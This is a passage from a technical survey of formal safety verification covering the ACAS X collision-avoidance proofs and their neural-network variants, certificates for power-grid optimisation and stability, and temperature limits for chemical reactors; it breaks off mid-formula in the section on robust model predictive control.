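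Jeannin and colleagues therefore define a second condition, "safeable". An advisory is safeable if it is safe or if later advisories can still make it safe. To test this, they calculate the lowest and highest paths the aircraft could take. For an initial climb advisory, the weakest permitted response gives the lowest path, and an assumed strongest response gives the highest. The aircraft is somewhere between the two when the second advisory takes effect. They then extend the lowest path with the strongest available climb and the highest path with the strongest available descent. The advisory passes if the intruder stays clear below the extended lowest path or clear above the extended highest path.

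Under this condition, the number of counterexamples fell from about 15 billion to between 32 and 899 million, even though the check now covered all 648 billion states. The table gives results for the two extreme assumptions about the pilot. In the "steady pilot" columns, the pilot hardly accelerates before complying and then complies exactly. In the "erratic pilot" columns, the pilot may accelerate in either direction at up to g/2 before complying, and may then exceed the minimum acceleration by up to g/4.

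| Delay before following first and second advisory | Steady pilot: counterexamples (millions) | Steady pilot: no safe advisory (billions) | Erratic pilot: counterexamples (millions) | Erratic pilot: no safe advisory (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s, 1 s | 266 | 11.0 | 399 | 11.0 |
| 1 s, 2 s | 100 | 11.3 | 164 | 11.7 |
| 3 s, 5 s | 39 | 11.5 | 669 | 12.9 |
| 5 s, 7 s | 32 | 11.6 | 899 | 14.2 |

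With a steady pilot, the number of counterexamples falls as the pilot gets slower, because a state counts as a counterexample only if some other advisory would have worked, and fewer advisories work when the pilot is slower. This fall is not an improvement, since the number of states with no provably safe advisory rises by about 600 million over the same rows.

### Real faults and false alarms

Some counterexamples revealed real faults. In one, the pilot's own aircraft is climbing at 1,980 ft/min, and an intruder 600 ft above it is descending at 1,500 ft/min. They are 4,000 ft apart horizontally and closing at 200 ft/s. If neither changes course, they pass 20 seconds later, about 560 ft apart vertically. The table's advisory is "do not climb". If the pilot obeys it and levels off, they pass only about 30 ft apart vertically. A later advisory might still prevent this, but the first one created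 the danger. ACAS X's engineers had independently found the same behaviour in simulations and were correcting it in a later version. The 2015 paper traces a similar case to poor estimates of horizontal timing in the table.

A counterexample to the correctable condition is more serious, because no later advisory is guaranteed to help. In one case, both aircraft are descending, with the intruder 300 ft above and descending faster. They are 1,500 ft apart horizontally and closing at only 90 ft/s, so they will be within horizontal range for 7 seconds. The table advises the pilot, who is already descending at 2,000 ft/min, to maintain the descent. The strongest advisory available calls for 2,500 ft/min, which is too little to get clear. An initial advisory to climb would have worked.

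Other counterexamples are harmless, because the conditions are sufficient for safety but not necessary. Suppose the intruder is well above the aircraft and moving away, at a horizontal distance of exactly 500 ft. A climb advisory fails the strict condition, yet a near mid-air collision would require infinite upward acceleration. The correctable condition is also stricter than necessary. It requires a single follow-up advisory, fixed in advance, that works for every path the pilot might take in the meantime, whereas the real system selects the follow-up after observing the pilot's actual path. The worst cases also include pilots who accelerate at g/2 in the wrong direction, which may never happen.

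Jeannin and colleagues turned many of the counterexamples into simulated encounters for the complete ACAS X system, which resolved many of those that violated only the strict condition. They also gave the developers a set based on the correctable condition for further testing. The researchers did not measure what share of the counterexamples are harmless.

### Between the grid points

The safe regions are proved for all positions and speeds, but the comparison with the table covers only the table's grid points. The system interpolates the scores between grid points, so it can issue an advisory that scores best at none of the surrounding points. For example, suppose "climb" scores 10, "descend" 0 and "do not climb" 8 at one grid point, and "climb" scores 0, "descend" 10 and "do not climb" 8 at the next. Halfway between them, the scores are 5, 5 and 8, so the system issues "do not climb".

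For this reason, Jeannin and colleagues call the comparison a thorough test and not a verification. Some of the gaps between grid points are large. Relative height has a grid point every 50 ft when the aircraft are within 400 ft of each other vertically, but the last step runs from 4,000 to 8,000 ft. The researchers proposed checking whole cells of the grid by finding every advisory that could be best somewhere in a cell, then testing whether any of these is unsafe there.

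They also discussed with the developers how to build the safe regions into ACAS X itself. One option was to add a heavy penalty to the optimisation for advisories outside their safe regions. Another was a runtime monitor that would replace such an advisory with a safe one if one existed. The monitor would test the condition at the actual state, so the gaps between grid points would no longer matter. The guarantee would still depend on the model's assumptions about the two aircraft and the pilot.

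### What the safe regions assume

Those assumptions are strong. The intruder must fly in a straight line at constant horizontal and vertical speed, and the pilot's own aircraft must not turn or change its horizontal speed. The system must know the exact position and velocity of both aircraft. The pilot must comply within the stated delay and with at least the stated acceleration, and how often real pilots do so has to be measured.

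The proofs also cover only one intruder, which has no collision avoidance system of its own. They therefore leave out encounters in which the two aircraft's systems coordinate their advice. ACAS X handles this coordination by adjusting the scores in flight, but the comparison ignored such adjustments, including those for nearby ground.

Jeannin and colleagues defend the assumption of steady flight by arguing that most aircraft fly straight most of the time, so ACAS X should at least handle that case. The comparison is therefore useful for finding faults, since an advisory that fails against a steady intruder needs an explanation. It is a weaker basis for a safety guarantee, because an intruder's pilot who sees the danger will probably manoeuvre.

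### Intruders that manoeuvre

Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2022), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, relaxed that assumption by treating the encounter as a game between the pilot and the intruder. The intruder may change its vertical acceleration as often as it likes, up to a limit c in either direction. The pilot knows the limit but not the intruder's actual acceleration, since ACAS X tracks only position and velocity. They proved that the pilot has a winning strategy, a way of choosing the aircraft's acceleration that prevents a near mid-air collision whatever the intruder does.

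For a climb advisory, the strategy is to accelerate upwards at a + c, where a is the minimum that the original model requires. Even if the intruder accelerates upwards at c, the aircraft's upward acceleration relative to it is still at least a. Their relative motion is therefore no worse than in the original proof, so the same safe region works.

The pilot's aircraft must be able to out-accelerate the intruder. If the intruder can accelerate at g/4, the pilot's aircraft needs g/2, twice what ACAS X's designers assume for a first advisory. After the aircraft reaches the advised rate, the strategy keeps accelerating at c in case the intruder is doing the same, and the model sets no limit on the resulting climb rate. The advised rate is also relative to the intruder, so if the intruder climbs, the pilot has to climb faster.

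The guarantee about the pilot is weaker too. The earlier theorem covers every response that complies with the advisory, but the game theorem shows only that at least one successful response exists. A pilot who reads "climb at 1,500 ft/min" on a display does not learn the winning strategy from it. In the most advanced version, which allows later corrections, the strategy also requires detecting the exact moment the relative climb rate is about to leave its permitted range.

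A separate model lets the intruder vary the closing speed by turning or changing speed, as long as it does not turn to chase the other aircraft. An advisory must then be safe for every closing speed from zero to a stated maximum. In the earlier example of two aircraft at the same altitude with a prompt pilot, an intruder closing at 200 ft/s would need to be about 1,600 ft away for the advisory to be safe. If the closing speed could rise to 800 ft/s at any moment, the distance would again be about 4,900 ft. This model does not allow later corrections, and none of the models lets the intruder manoeuvre both horizontally and vertically in the same encounter.

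The proofs also grew, from 163 steps and 18 seconds of checking for the simplest model, with a steady intruder, to 2,782 steps and 23 minutes for the model with later corrections and a vertically manoeuvring intruder. Cleaveland and colleagues did not repeat the comparison with the ACAS X table, so the counts from that comparison apply only to intruders in steady flight.

### Neural networks for drones

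ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, can also advise turns. In the most studied designs, it advises a left or right turn at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second, or no action. According to *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020), its table of scores takes up more than 2 gigabytes, too much for older aircraft computers. An alternative design replaces the table with 45 neural networks that approximate the scores in about 3 megabytes. These networks made ACAS Xu one of the most popular test cases for neural network verification.

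Much of that work proves only properties of the network's output. A typical property is that the network advises a turn if the intruder is directly ahead and approaching. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) reports proofs for 177 regions of the input space. In 125 regions, the network gave the same advisory throughout, and in the other 52 the proof ruled out particular wrong advisories.

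Such a proof covers a single decision, but whether aircraft collide depends on a long sequence of decisions. A network can correctly advise a turn when an intruder is ahead but do so too late, or reverse that advice 10 seconds later.

An input-output check can establish safety if the property checked is a proved safe region, because the region's proof already accounts for the aircraft's motion. Adler and Jeannin note in *Formal Verification of Collision Avoidance for Turning Maneuvers in UAVs* that researchers have used the vertical safe regions of ACAS X this way for networks that give vertical advice. They derived their own safe region for turns, but only for a stationary obstacle and a turn through a fixed angle. ACAS Xu's advisories specify a turn rate but no final angle, so the region does not yet apply to them.

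Bak and Tran analysed the full loop of network and aircraft by working backwards from collisions. They rounded the network's inputs to a grid, so that the network behaves like a finite table, and divided all possible near mid-air collisions into 1.27 million sets of states. For each set, they computed where the aircraft could have been one second earlier and checked whether the network would have issued the advisory that led there. They repeated this until no earlier state remained or the aircraft were far enough apart for the encounter to begin. If no collision traces back to a valid start, the rounded system is safe.

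The test conditions were easy for the networks. The intruder flew straight, the sensors were perfect and the aircraft followed every advisory at once. The search still found a collision within about a minute, and the collision also occurred with the original, unrounded network. In one case, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the network's advice turned it back.

Bak and Tran did prove the rounded system safe under narrower conditions, when the drone flew at 1,000 to 1,200 ft/s, though only at the one-second intervals they checked. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes, but it does not extend to the original network. At slightly lower speeds the proof failed, and the search found a collision at 964 ft/s under the original network.

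Random simulation would probably have missed that case. Bak and Tran ran 150 million simulated encounters in which the aircraft started at different altitudes and converged vertically. The simulations averaged 0.07 collisions per 1.5 million runs, and no collision involved a drone flying faster than 343 ft/s.

Other closed-loop studies, however, have found simpler systems safe. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* verified two open-source systems modelled on early versions of ACAS Xa and ACAS Xu. Bak and Tran explain that the analysis of the turning system fixed the two aircraft's speeds at 200 and 185 ft/s. When they fixed the same speeds, they found that the rounded version of the larger ACAS Xu networks was also safe. The two studies' verdicts therefore differ mainly because their guarantees have to cover different ranges of speeds.

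### A network with a list of its errors

A newer approach avoids having to trust the network. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, compared a network's advisory with the original table at every grid point and stored each disagreement in a second, smaller table. The system checks the smaller table first and uses the network only if it finds no entry there. They built such systems for the two open-source designs, which have about 2 million and 36 million grid points. In the best configurations, the networks were right for at least 97 per cent of the points. The combined system was almost 1,000 times smaller than the original table for turn advice and more than 10 times smaller for vertical advice.

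The compressed version matches the original table at every grid point, but this is an output guarantee, so a perfect copy of the run 13 table would include all of its counterexamples. Like the comparison by Jeannin and colleagues, the guarantee covers only the grid points. An earlier version of the method covered the continuous regions between them, but only for aircraft at the same altitude and one fixed pair of speeds. The tables for the full ACAS Xa and ACAS Xu standards are up to 10,000 times larger than those Christensen and colleagues compressed.

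### Standards and deployment

In the 2015 paper, ACAS X was expected to enter service on airliners around 2020. Standards now exist for ACAS Xa and ACAS Xu, but *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for Advanced Air Mobility* (2026) still describes TCAS as the system used in commercial aviation and ACAS X as the next generation. It also lists ACAS Xr, a variant for helicopters. Christensen and colleagues say that ACAS X cannot run on current aircraft computers, citing a recent flight management computer with 512 megabytes of memory.

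FAA operational guidance already covers ACAS Xa. According to the same survey, the guidance acknowledges that tracking errors may cause both TCAS and ACAS Xa to issue false advisories, and that an aircraft may briefly track itself as a threat. The safe regions do not account for such errors because they are based on the assumption of perfect sensing.

The design has also changed since the comparison. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) cites a 2022 validation report by EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, on a proposed change to ACAS Xa. The safe regions can be reused for any version because they represent the pilot's delay, the accelerations and the advised rates as symbols. The counterexample counts apply only to the run 13 table, so a later table would need its own comparison.

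## Optimisation certificates and stability bounds for power grids

The train and aircraft proofs follow one or two moving bodies, whereas a power grid has thousands of connected parts, and a change at any of them alters voltages and currents at the others almost at once. Circuit laws describe these effects accurately. Most of the time the grid is also close to a steady state, whose equations don't involve change over time. Engineers can therefore treat much of grid operation as an optimisation problem, in which they look for the cheapest steady state that the circuit laws allow, or the one that breaks a limit by the most.

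### The circuit model

A bus is a node of the grid where lines, generators or customers connect. In an alternating-current (AC) grid, the voltage at each bus rises and falls as a wave. The wave at bus i has a size Vᵢ and an angle θᵢ, which measures how far the wave runs ahead of the one at a reference bus. Active power, measured in megawatts (MW), does useful work. Reactive power, measured in megavars (Mvar), flows back and forth between the equipment's electric and magnetic fields and strongly affects the voltage. Engineers usually give quantities "per unit" (pu), as multiples of a reference value, so a voltage of 1.05 pu is 5 per cent above nominal.

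Ohm's law fixes the flow on each line. If a line has reactance x and negligible resistance, the active power flowing from bus i to bus j is

p = VᵢVⱼ sin(θᵢ − θⱼ)/x

At every bus, generation minus demand must equal the total flow into the lines, for both real and reactive power. The specification requires each voltage to stay within a band, often 0.9 to 1.1 per unit, each line's flow to stay below the level at which the line overheats, and each generator's output to stay between its minimum and maximum.

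The AC optimal power flow problem is to find the cheapest generator outputs that satisfy the grid's physical and operating constraints. *The Power Grid Library for Benchmarking AC Optimal Power Flow Algorithms* (Babaeinejadsarookolaee, Christie and colleagues, 2019) sets out a standard version of the problem and a library of test networks, PGLib. The problem is NP-hard even for networks without loops, so no known method solves every large case quickly.

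### Why the problem is hard, and how to relax it

A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. When the set of allowed solutions and the cost function are both convex, a solution that no small change can improve is the best of all allowed solutions. The products and sines in the flow equations make the set of allowed solutions non-convex. The average of two valid operating points is usually not valid, and an algorithm can stop at a solution that is better than those nearby but worse than one farther away.

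Kocuk, Dey and Sun (2014), in *Inexactness of SDP Relaxation and Valid Inequalities for Optimal Power Flow*, isolate the difficulty by changing the variables. For each line, let

cᵢᵢ = Vᵢ², cᵢⱼ = VᵢVⱼ cos(θᵢ − θⱼ), sᵢⱼ = VᵢVⱼ sin(θᵢ − θⱼ)

The power balance equations are linear in these variables. For a network without loops, all the non-convexity is now in one equation per line, which follows from sin² + cos² = 1:

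cᵢⱼ² + sᵢⱼ² = cᵢᵢcⱼⱼ

This equation describes the surface of a cone. Changing = to ≤ adds the cone's interior, which makes the set convex. The cone relaxation also drops the requirement that the angle differences around each loop in the network add up to zero.

Every real operating point satisfies the relaxed conditions, so the relaxed set is an over-approximation of the real one, and its cheapest point cannot cost more than the cheapest real point. Solving the relaxed problem therefore gives a proven lower bound on cost. The cost of any operating point that satisfies the original equations is an upper bound. The bounds are tighter when the gap between them, as a share of the upper bound, is smaller. If the gap is 1 per cent, no other choice of outputs can cut the cost of that operating point by more than 1 per cent.

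This certificate covers only cost, but the same relaxation can bound a danger if the solver maximises a voltage or a line flow instead of minimising cost.

### A two-bus example

Kocuk and colleagues work through a network of two buses, each with a generator, joined by one line. Generator 1 costs 5.0 per MW and must produce at least 75 MW. Generator 2 costs 1.2 per MW and must produce at least 70 MW. Demand is 75 MW at bus 1 and 105 MW at bus 2. Running the expensive generator at its minimum and letting the cheap one supply the rest would cost 375 + 126 = 501, plus a little for losses. The relaxation gives 501.46.

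Reactive power makes that plan impossible. Bus 1 has a surplus of 84.7 Mvar and bus 2 uses 22.8, which leaves 61.9 Mvar. Each generator can absorb at most 30, so the line has to absorb at least 1.9. A real line absorbs reactive power in proportion to the square of its current, and here the current is too low unless the expensive generator sends roughly 16 MW across the line. The cone relaxation allows the line to absorb the remaining 1.9 Mvar without that flow. The true minimum cost is 563.56, so the relaxation's optimality gap is 11 per cent.

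| Demand, as a share of the original | True minimum cost | Proved lower bound | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 499.15 | 499.15 | 0% |
| 100% | 563.56 | 501.46 | 11.0% |
| 101% | 641.21 | 503.76 | 21.4% |
| 102% | no solution | 506.07 | none |
| 292% | no solution | 1,608.75 | none |

At 102 per cent, the flow needed to absorb the surplus would push the cheap generator below its 70 MW minimum, so no valid operating point exists. The relaxed problem, however, has a solution until demand is nearly three times the original. As with any over-approximation, a solution to the relaxed problem is no evidence that the grid can run, but if the relaxed problem has no solution, neither does the real one. Babaeinejadsarookolaee and colleagues used this lack of a solution to prove that two test cases in a widely used software package have no valid operating point.

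### Gaps on the standard networks

Under normal conditions, the cone relaxation left a gap below 3 per cent on all but five of PGLib's 57 networks. The largest network, with 30,000 buses, had a gap of 2.89 per cent after a two-minute computation. The other five had gaps of 5.95, 6.40, 14.55, 15.11 and 18.84 per cent. They include networks of 5 and 30 buses and two of about 6,500, so size does not explain the larger gaps. *EPIGRIDS* (2026) reproduced the library's published baseline for large synthetic grids to four or five significant digits.

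Heavy load often loosens the bound. In the library's heavily loaded versions of the same networks, 15 gaps exceed 10 per cent, and the gap for one 30-bus network rises from 0.06 to 44.61 per cent. An operator with little spare capacity may therefore get the least informative certificate.

Later work suggests that the large gaps on the smaller networks come from loose bounds, not from cheaper operating points that the solver missed. *Strengthening the SDP Relaxation of AC Power Flows* (2015) notes that ordinary solvers find the true optimum in the vast majority of test cases, although they cannot prove it. In *Proving Global Optimality of ACOPF Solutions* (2019), Gopinath, Hijazi and colleagues proved optimality for many of the hard cases with a stronger relaxation, which constrains groups of buses jointly instead of one line at a time. It reduced the 30-bus network's gap from 18.84 per cent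 to 0.00 per cent.

Where that was not enough, they tightened the bounds on each variable by computing the smallest and largest values it can take in the relaxed problem without exceeding the best known cost. The narrower ranges shrink the relaxed set, which may allow the ranges to be narrowed again. All 48 PGLib cases they tested, with up to 300 buses, ended with a gap below 1 per cent. Ten of them needed tightening, and the slowest took four and a half hours on a small cluster of computers. In a second library, two cases stayed at 1.9 and 2.7 per cent.

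A computation that takes hours is too slow for an operator whose demand forecast changes during the day. In *Strengthening AC optimal power flow relaxation through offline bound tightening*, An, Crozier and Dey (2026) computed ranges in advance that hold for every demand within 10 per cent of nominal, which is the disturbance set here. They then reused those ranges with a simpler, linear relaxation. The average gap was 4.32 per cent, compared with 3.80 when they repeated the tightening for each new demand, but the typical time fell from 2,566 seconds to 9.4. On one 30-bus network, the gaps were large with both methods, at 18 and 22 per cent.

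A relaxation's solution can be physically unusable even when the discrepancy inside the relaxation is small. *Enhancing Power Systems Transmission Adequacy via Optimal BESS Siting and Sizing* (2026), a study of where to place batteries, reports slack in the cone constraint of about a millionth of a unit or less. In the true AC equations, however, the resulting voltages left power at some buses out of balance by about 0.1 pu. The lower bound on cost still holds, but an operator needs a separate solution that satisfies the AC equations.

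### Neural networks in place of the solver

A neural network trained on solved examples can predict good generator outputs hundreds or thousands of times faster than a solver. But its predictions can violate operating limits, and testing it on sampled demands may miss the worst violations. *Learning Optimal Power Flow* (Venzke, Qu and colleagues, 2020) introduced the first framework for proving how large a violation can get over a whole range of demands.

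Their networks use a common type of neuron that outputs y = max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of its inputs. If z is known to lie between L and U, with L negative and U positive, a yes-or-no variable b reproduces the neuron exactly:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ Ub, y ≤ z − L(1 − b)

If z is 2, b must be 1, because b = 0 would require y to be at most 0 and at least 2. The remaining conditions then force y = 2. If z is −2, b must be 0, and y is 0. Writing every neuron this way turns the neural network and the grid's limits into a mixed-integer linear program, which has linear conditions and some whole-number variables. A solver then searches all demands for the largest violation. If it finishes, it returns the exact worst case and the demand that causes it.

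Venzke and colleagues let each load vary independently between 60 and 100 per cent of its maximum. They compared the exact worst cases with the worst among 100,000 sampled demands, and averaged over five trained networks for each grid:

| Buses | Generator limits: worst sampled (MW) | Generator limits: true worst (MW) | Line limits: worst sampled (MW) | Line limits: true worst (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
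| 9 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 57 | 4.2 | 23.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 118 | 149.4 | 997.8 | 15.6 | 510.8 |
| 300 | 474.5 | 3,658.5 | 692.7 | 3,449.3 |

The abstract puts the difference at up to one order of magnitude. In the full results, the ratio averages 6.7 and reaches 32.7 for line limits on the 118-bus grid. The proved figures are exact, so these ratios measure what sampling missed, not looseness in the bound. For the 57-bus grid, by contrast, the proof ruled out any overloaded line.

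The worst cases lay at the edges of the demand range. On three of the grids, narrowing the range from 60–100 to 68–92 per cent cut every worst case by more than four-fifths. An operator can therefore get a tighter guarantee by training a network on a wider range of demands than it will meet in use, but the guarantee depends on demand staying in the narrower range.

All these results use the "DC" version of the problem, a linear approximation that holds voltage magnitudes constant and leaves out reactive power. A bound that is exact for the DC model may be false for the AC grid, because the model does not cover every possible behaviour of the grid. The model also cannot express a voltage limit.

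### Guarantees for the full AC equations

Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, computed bounds for the full AC equations on grids of 57 to 793 buses. Exact encoding is too slow at this scale, so they enclosed each curved function between straight lines and propagated the resulting ranges through the neural network, which gives a sound but looser bound. This method is fast enough to repeat during training, so they added the bound on the worst violation to the quantity that training minimises. After training, a slower verifier divided the problem into smaller pieces to tighten the bound.

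Their main design predicts the voltage at every bus, and simple formulas then give all other quantities from those voltages. The table compares versions trained with and without the penalty. The sampled column gives the penalised version's worst violation in 5,000 test cases.

| Buses | Voltage: proved limit without penalty (pu) | Voltage: proved limit with penalty (pu) | Voltage: worst sampled (pu) | Generator active power: proved limit without penalty (pu) | Generator active power: proved limit with penalty (pu) |
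|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 3.44 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 68.89 | 0.73 |
| 118 | 1.32 | 0.38 | 0.02 | 70.98 | 2.32 |
| 300 | 2.73 | 0.37 | 0.08 | 171.85 | 17.20 |
| 793 | 53.0 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 3,820 | 4.66 |

A proved limit of 53 pu, or 53 times the nominal voltage, is too loose to be useful. The improved limit of 0.35 pu is still larger than the 0.2 pu width of the permitted band (0.9 to 1.1 pu), so it would not justify letting the neural network run a grid unsupervised. The true worst case for the 793-bus grid is between 0.05 and 0.35 pu. For line flows, training eliminated every possible violation on the 57-bus grid and reduced the proved limit by a factor of at least seven on the others.

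Much of the remaining looseness comes from the verifier. Giraud and colleagues shrank the range of demands until little variation was left, but the proved violations were still large. The search also had a time limit of 100 or 300 seconds. Some grids are also inherently difficult, because a line with very low reactance turns a small voltage error into a huge current error. With a reactance of 0.0002 pu, a voltage error of 0.01 pu becomes a current error of about 50 pu.

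Another problem is that the network's predicted voltages imply a demand at each bus that differs from the real demand. On the 793-bus grid, the penalised version matched individual active loads to only 84.9 per cent on average, down from 89.5 without the penalty, and reactive loads to 72.0 per cent, down from 81.7. A proof that the predicted voltages stay within limits is an output guarantee and does not bound the grid's real voltages, which will differ because customers do not draw exactly the power the prediction implies.

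Giraud and colleagues also tested a design that predicts only the generators' settings and uses a conventional power flow calculation to find the rest. This balances power exactly, and the proved violations of generator voltage limits fell to 0.10 pu or less. But the verifier cannot analyse the iterative calculation, so there is no guarantee for line flows or for voltages at other buses. On the 300-bus grid, sampling alone found a line violation of 1.77 pu. *Reachability-Based Formal Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Node and Edge Features* (2026) extends verification to neural networks whose structure mirrors the grid's buses and lines. This approach has so far been tested on grids of up to 118 buses.

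### The single-failure rule

A grid that is within all its limits now may exceed one as soon as a line fails. Operators therefore follow the N-1 rule, which requires a grid with N components to stay within its limits after losing any one of them. For example, if two identical lines that can each carry 100 MW supply a city, sending 160 MW over them satisfies the ordinary limits, but if one line fails, the other must carry all 160. Under N-1 the operator may send only 100 MW, unless the surviving line can tolerate a brief overload while generators adjust. With three such lines, the limit is 200 MW out of 300. The rule leaves some capacity unused, but the unused share falls as the network gains alternative routes.

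The standard PGLib problem does not include N-1. To include it, an engineer must add a set of circuit equations for every failure. The library's 30,000-bus network has 35,393 branches, so line and transformer failures alone would make the problem more than 35,000 times larger. Covering every pair of simultaneous branch failures would take about 626 million cases.

Operators save time by screening, which means running the full calculation only for failures that a quick estimate marks as dangerous. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (2026) shows that when a learned controller changes the conditions for which engineers tuned the screen, a fixed screen can skip failures that would overload a line. The paper's method uses real AC calculations to check each action after the controller chooses it, so it does not depend on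 the controller being reliable.

### Whether the grid reaches its new steady state

An N-1 check establishes that an acceptable steady state exists after a failure, but not that the grid will reach it. A short circuit can stop a generator from delivering power while its turbine keeps driving it. The rotor speeds up, and if it gets too far ahead of the rest of the grid, the generator loses synchronism and has to disconnect.

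Engineers can rule this out with a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that can only fall as the system moves. Take one generator connected to a large grid. Its rotor angle δ, measured against the grid, follows

Mδ″ = P − K sin δ − dδ′

where M represents inertia, P the turbine's power, K the most power the line can transfer, and d damping. With P = 1 and K = 2, the forces balance at 30° and at 150°. The first balance is stable and the second is not: beyond 150°, the rotor runs away. Now define

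E = M(δ′)²/2 + K(cos 30° − cos δ) − P(δ − 30°)

with angles in radians. The first term is the energy of motion and the other two are stored energy, as for a ball in a valley. Differentiating E and substituting the equation of motion leaves E′ = −d(δ′)², which is never positive. At 150° the stored energy is 1.37. A rotor that starts inside the valley with E below 1.37 can never cross the ridge, and damping brings it back to 30°.

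The certified region lies inside the true one, and this case is small enough to measure the gap numerically. The example uses M = 0.0318, typical of a large generator on a 50 Hz grid, and damping that draws an extra 0.1 pu when the rotor runs 1 per cent fast. At 30°, the certificate covers a rotor running up to 1.48 Hz fast, while the true limit is about 1.69 Hz. For a short circuit that blocks all output, a calculation that ignores damping certifies recovery if breakers clear the fault within 0.235 seconds. With damping included, the generator recovers from faults of up to about 0.265 seconds, roughly 0.03 seconds longer than certified.

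The certified time is much more sensitive to the state of the grid after the fault. If clearing the fault disconnects a line and K falls from 2 to 1.5, the certified time drops to 0.18 seconds. A breaker that opens after 0.22 seconds then misses the limit, though it would have met the limit for K = 2. In larger grids with several generators and lines that have resistance, the stored energy depends on the path the angles took as they changed. The simple formula is then no longer a Lyapunov function, and engineers have to find another or accept a smaller certified region.

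### Outside the steady-state model

Protection devices can change the network in the middle of a disturbance. They disconnect a line or a generator when a local measurement crosses a preset threshold, but a steady-state calculation does not include that threshold or the device's delay. If a voltage swing that would have died out causes a device to disconnect a generator, the grid has lost a second component and an N-1 certificate no longer applies. Steady-state calculations also leave out the fast control electronics of solar plants and batteries, which can interact with each other in fractions of a second.

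Each plant's limits, like the train's braking rate, are declared values that somebody has to get right. In *EPIGRIDS*, the stored data for a New England grid have 21 generating units running below their own minimum output. The units switched on cannot together produce less than 11,651 MW, but demand is 11,324 MW, so the optimal power flow problem has no solution as given. For a model of the western grid, using the units' true limits lowered the minimum cost by 2.0 per cent, as large as many of the relaxation gaps that researchers work to close.

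Even correct limits may be too simple. Babaeinejadsarookolaee and colleagues point out that the standard problem limits a generator's active and reactive power separately, although both heat the same windings, so a real machine may be unable to deliver both maxima at once. The standard problem also leaves out most of the adjustable equipment that operators use to control voltage. A plant may also absorb less reactive power than its operator has promised, a problem that gained attention with the 2025 Iberian blackout. The optimisation assumes that the plant will absorb the promised amount, so a smaller relaxation gap does not protect against a shortfall.

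## Worst-case computation for chemical reactors and plants

A chemical reactor's mass and energy balances are as dependable as a grid's circuit laws, but their constants are less dependable because reaction rates and cooling can change while the plant operates. An overheating reactor may also have no fallback as simple as full braking, because its unreacted material keeps producing heat.

### A stirred tank that can run away

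In a continuous stirred tank, reactant flows in, the mixture flows out at the same rate, and a stirrer keeps the contents uniform. Bo, Agyeman and colleagues (2023), in *Control invariant set enhanced safe reinforcement learning*, use a standard example with a heat-releasing reaction and a jacket of coolant around the tank. If c is the concentration of the reactant and T the temperature, the mass and energy balances are

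dc/dt = (q/V)(c_f − c) − kc

dT/dt = (q/V)(T_f − T) + (H/ρc_p)kc + (UA/Vρc_p)(T_c − T)

Here q is the flow, V the volume, c_f and T_f the concentration and temperature of the feed, H the heat released per mole, ρc_p the heat needed to warm a litre by one degree, UA the strength of the cooling and T_c the coolant temperature. The rate constant k follows the Arrhenius equation, k = k₀e^(−E/RT), where E is the energy that molecules need in order to react and R is the gas constant. With the published numbers, and time in minutes, the balances become

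dc/dt = 1 − c − kc

dT/dt = (350 − T) + 209kc + 2.09(T_c − T)

The rate constant is 0.14 per minute at 324.5 K, 1.0 at 350 K and 2.0 at 360 K. Near 350 K, a 10 K rise therefore doubles the reaction rate, while heat removal rises only linearly with temperature. Runaway occurs when heat production outpaces removal, so that warming causes further warming.

With the coolant at 300 K, heat production equals heat removal at both temperatures below. The table gives each rate as how fast that heat would warm the reactor's contents. The last two columns show how much production and removal rise per degree, once the concentration has adjusted.

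| Temperature (K) | Reactant converted | Heat produced and removed (K/min) | Extra production per degree | Extra removal per degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 324.5 | 12% | 25.7 | 1.9 | 3.1 |
| 350 | 50% | 104.6 | 3.7 | 3.1 |

At 324.5 K, the reactor returns to its original temperature after a small rise, because the rise increases heat removal more than heat production. At 350 K, a small rise keeps growing and doubles about every 15 seconds. The benchmark still requires the reactor to stay between 345 and 355 K, because it converts about four times as much reactant there. The reactor therefore needs a controller, which adjusts the coolant every 6 seconds.

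### Certifying a temperature limit

The coolant can be no colder than 285 K. At 355 K, the feed and the coldest coolant together lower the reactor temperature by 151 K per minute, while the reaction raises it by 297c K per minute, where c is the concentration in mol/L. Cooling therefore exceeds heating only if the concentration is below 0.51 mol/L. Above that concentration, the temperature passes the limit whatever the controller does.

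To certify the limit, engineers first replace each uncertain constant with a range. If the reaction may be 10 per cent faster than measured and the cooling 10 per cent weaker, the highest safe concentration at 355 K falls from 0.51 to 0.42 mol/L. They then compute the reachable set over the coming minutes and choose coolant temperatures that keep all of it within the limits. They have to check slower reactions as well as the fastest, because a slow reaction lets unreacted material build up, which can produce a larger burst of heat later.

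Bo and colleagues computed the largest set of states from which some permitted coolant temperature can always keep the reactor within its limits. The set spans the whole temperature band but only part of the concentration range. It shrank further when they allowed for disturbances in the feed.

Heinlein, Subramanian and Lucia (2024), in *Robust Model Predictive Control Exploiting Monotonicity Properties*, bound the reachable set with a box. In a monotone system, raising any variable or uncertain constant never lowers the next state, so the next states of the box's top and bottom corners bound the next state of every point in the box. A reactor is not monotone, because more heat means less reactant, so they split each equation into rising and falling parts and bound each part separately. The amount of computation then hardly depends on the number of uncertain constants, but the box includes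 states the system cannot reach, and this excess can accumulate from step to step.

### Tubes around a planned path

Model predictive control plans a sequence of inputs, applies the first, measures the result and plans again. An ordinary version uses its model's predictions as if they were exact, while a robust version surrounds the planned path with a tube that contains every deviation the disturbances could cause, and keeps the whole tube within the limits.

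Suppose each step adds a deviation of at most w and multiplies earlier deviations by at most L. After n steps the tube's radius is

w(Lⁿ − 1)/(L − 1)

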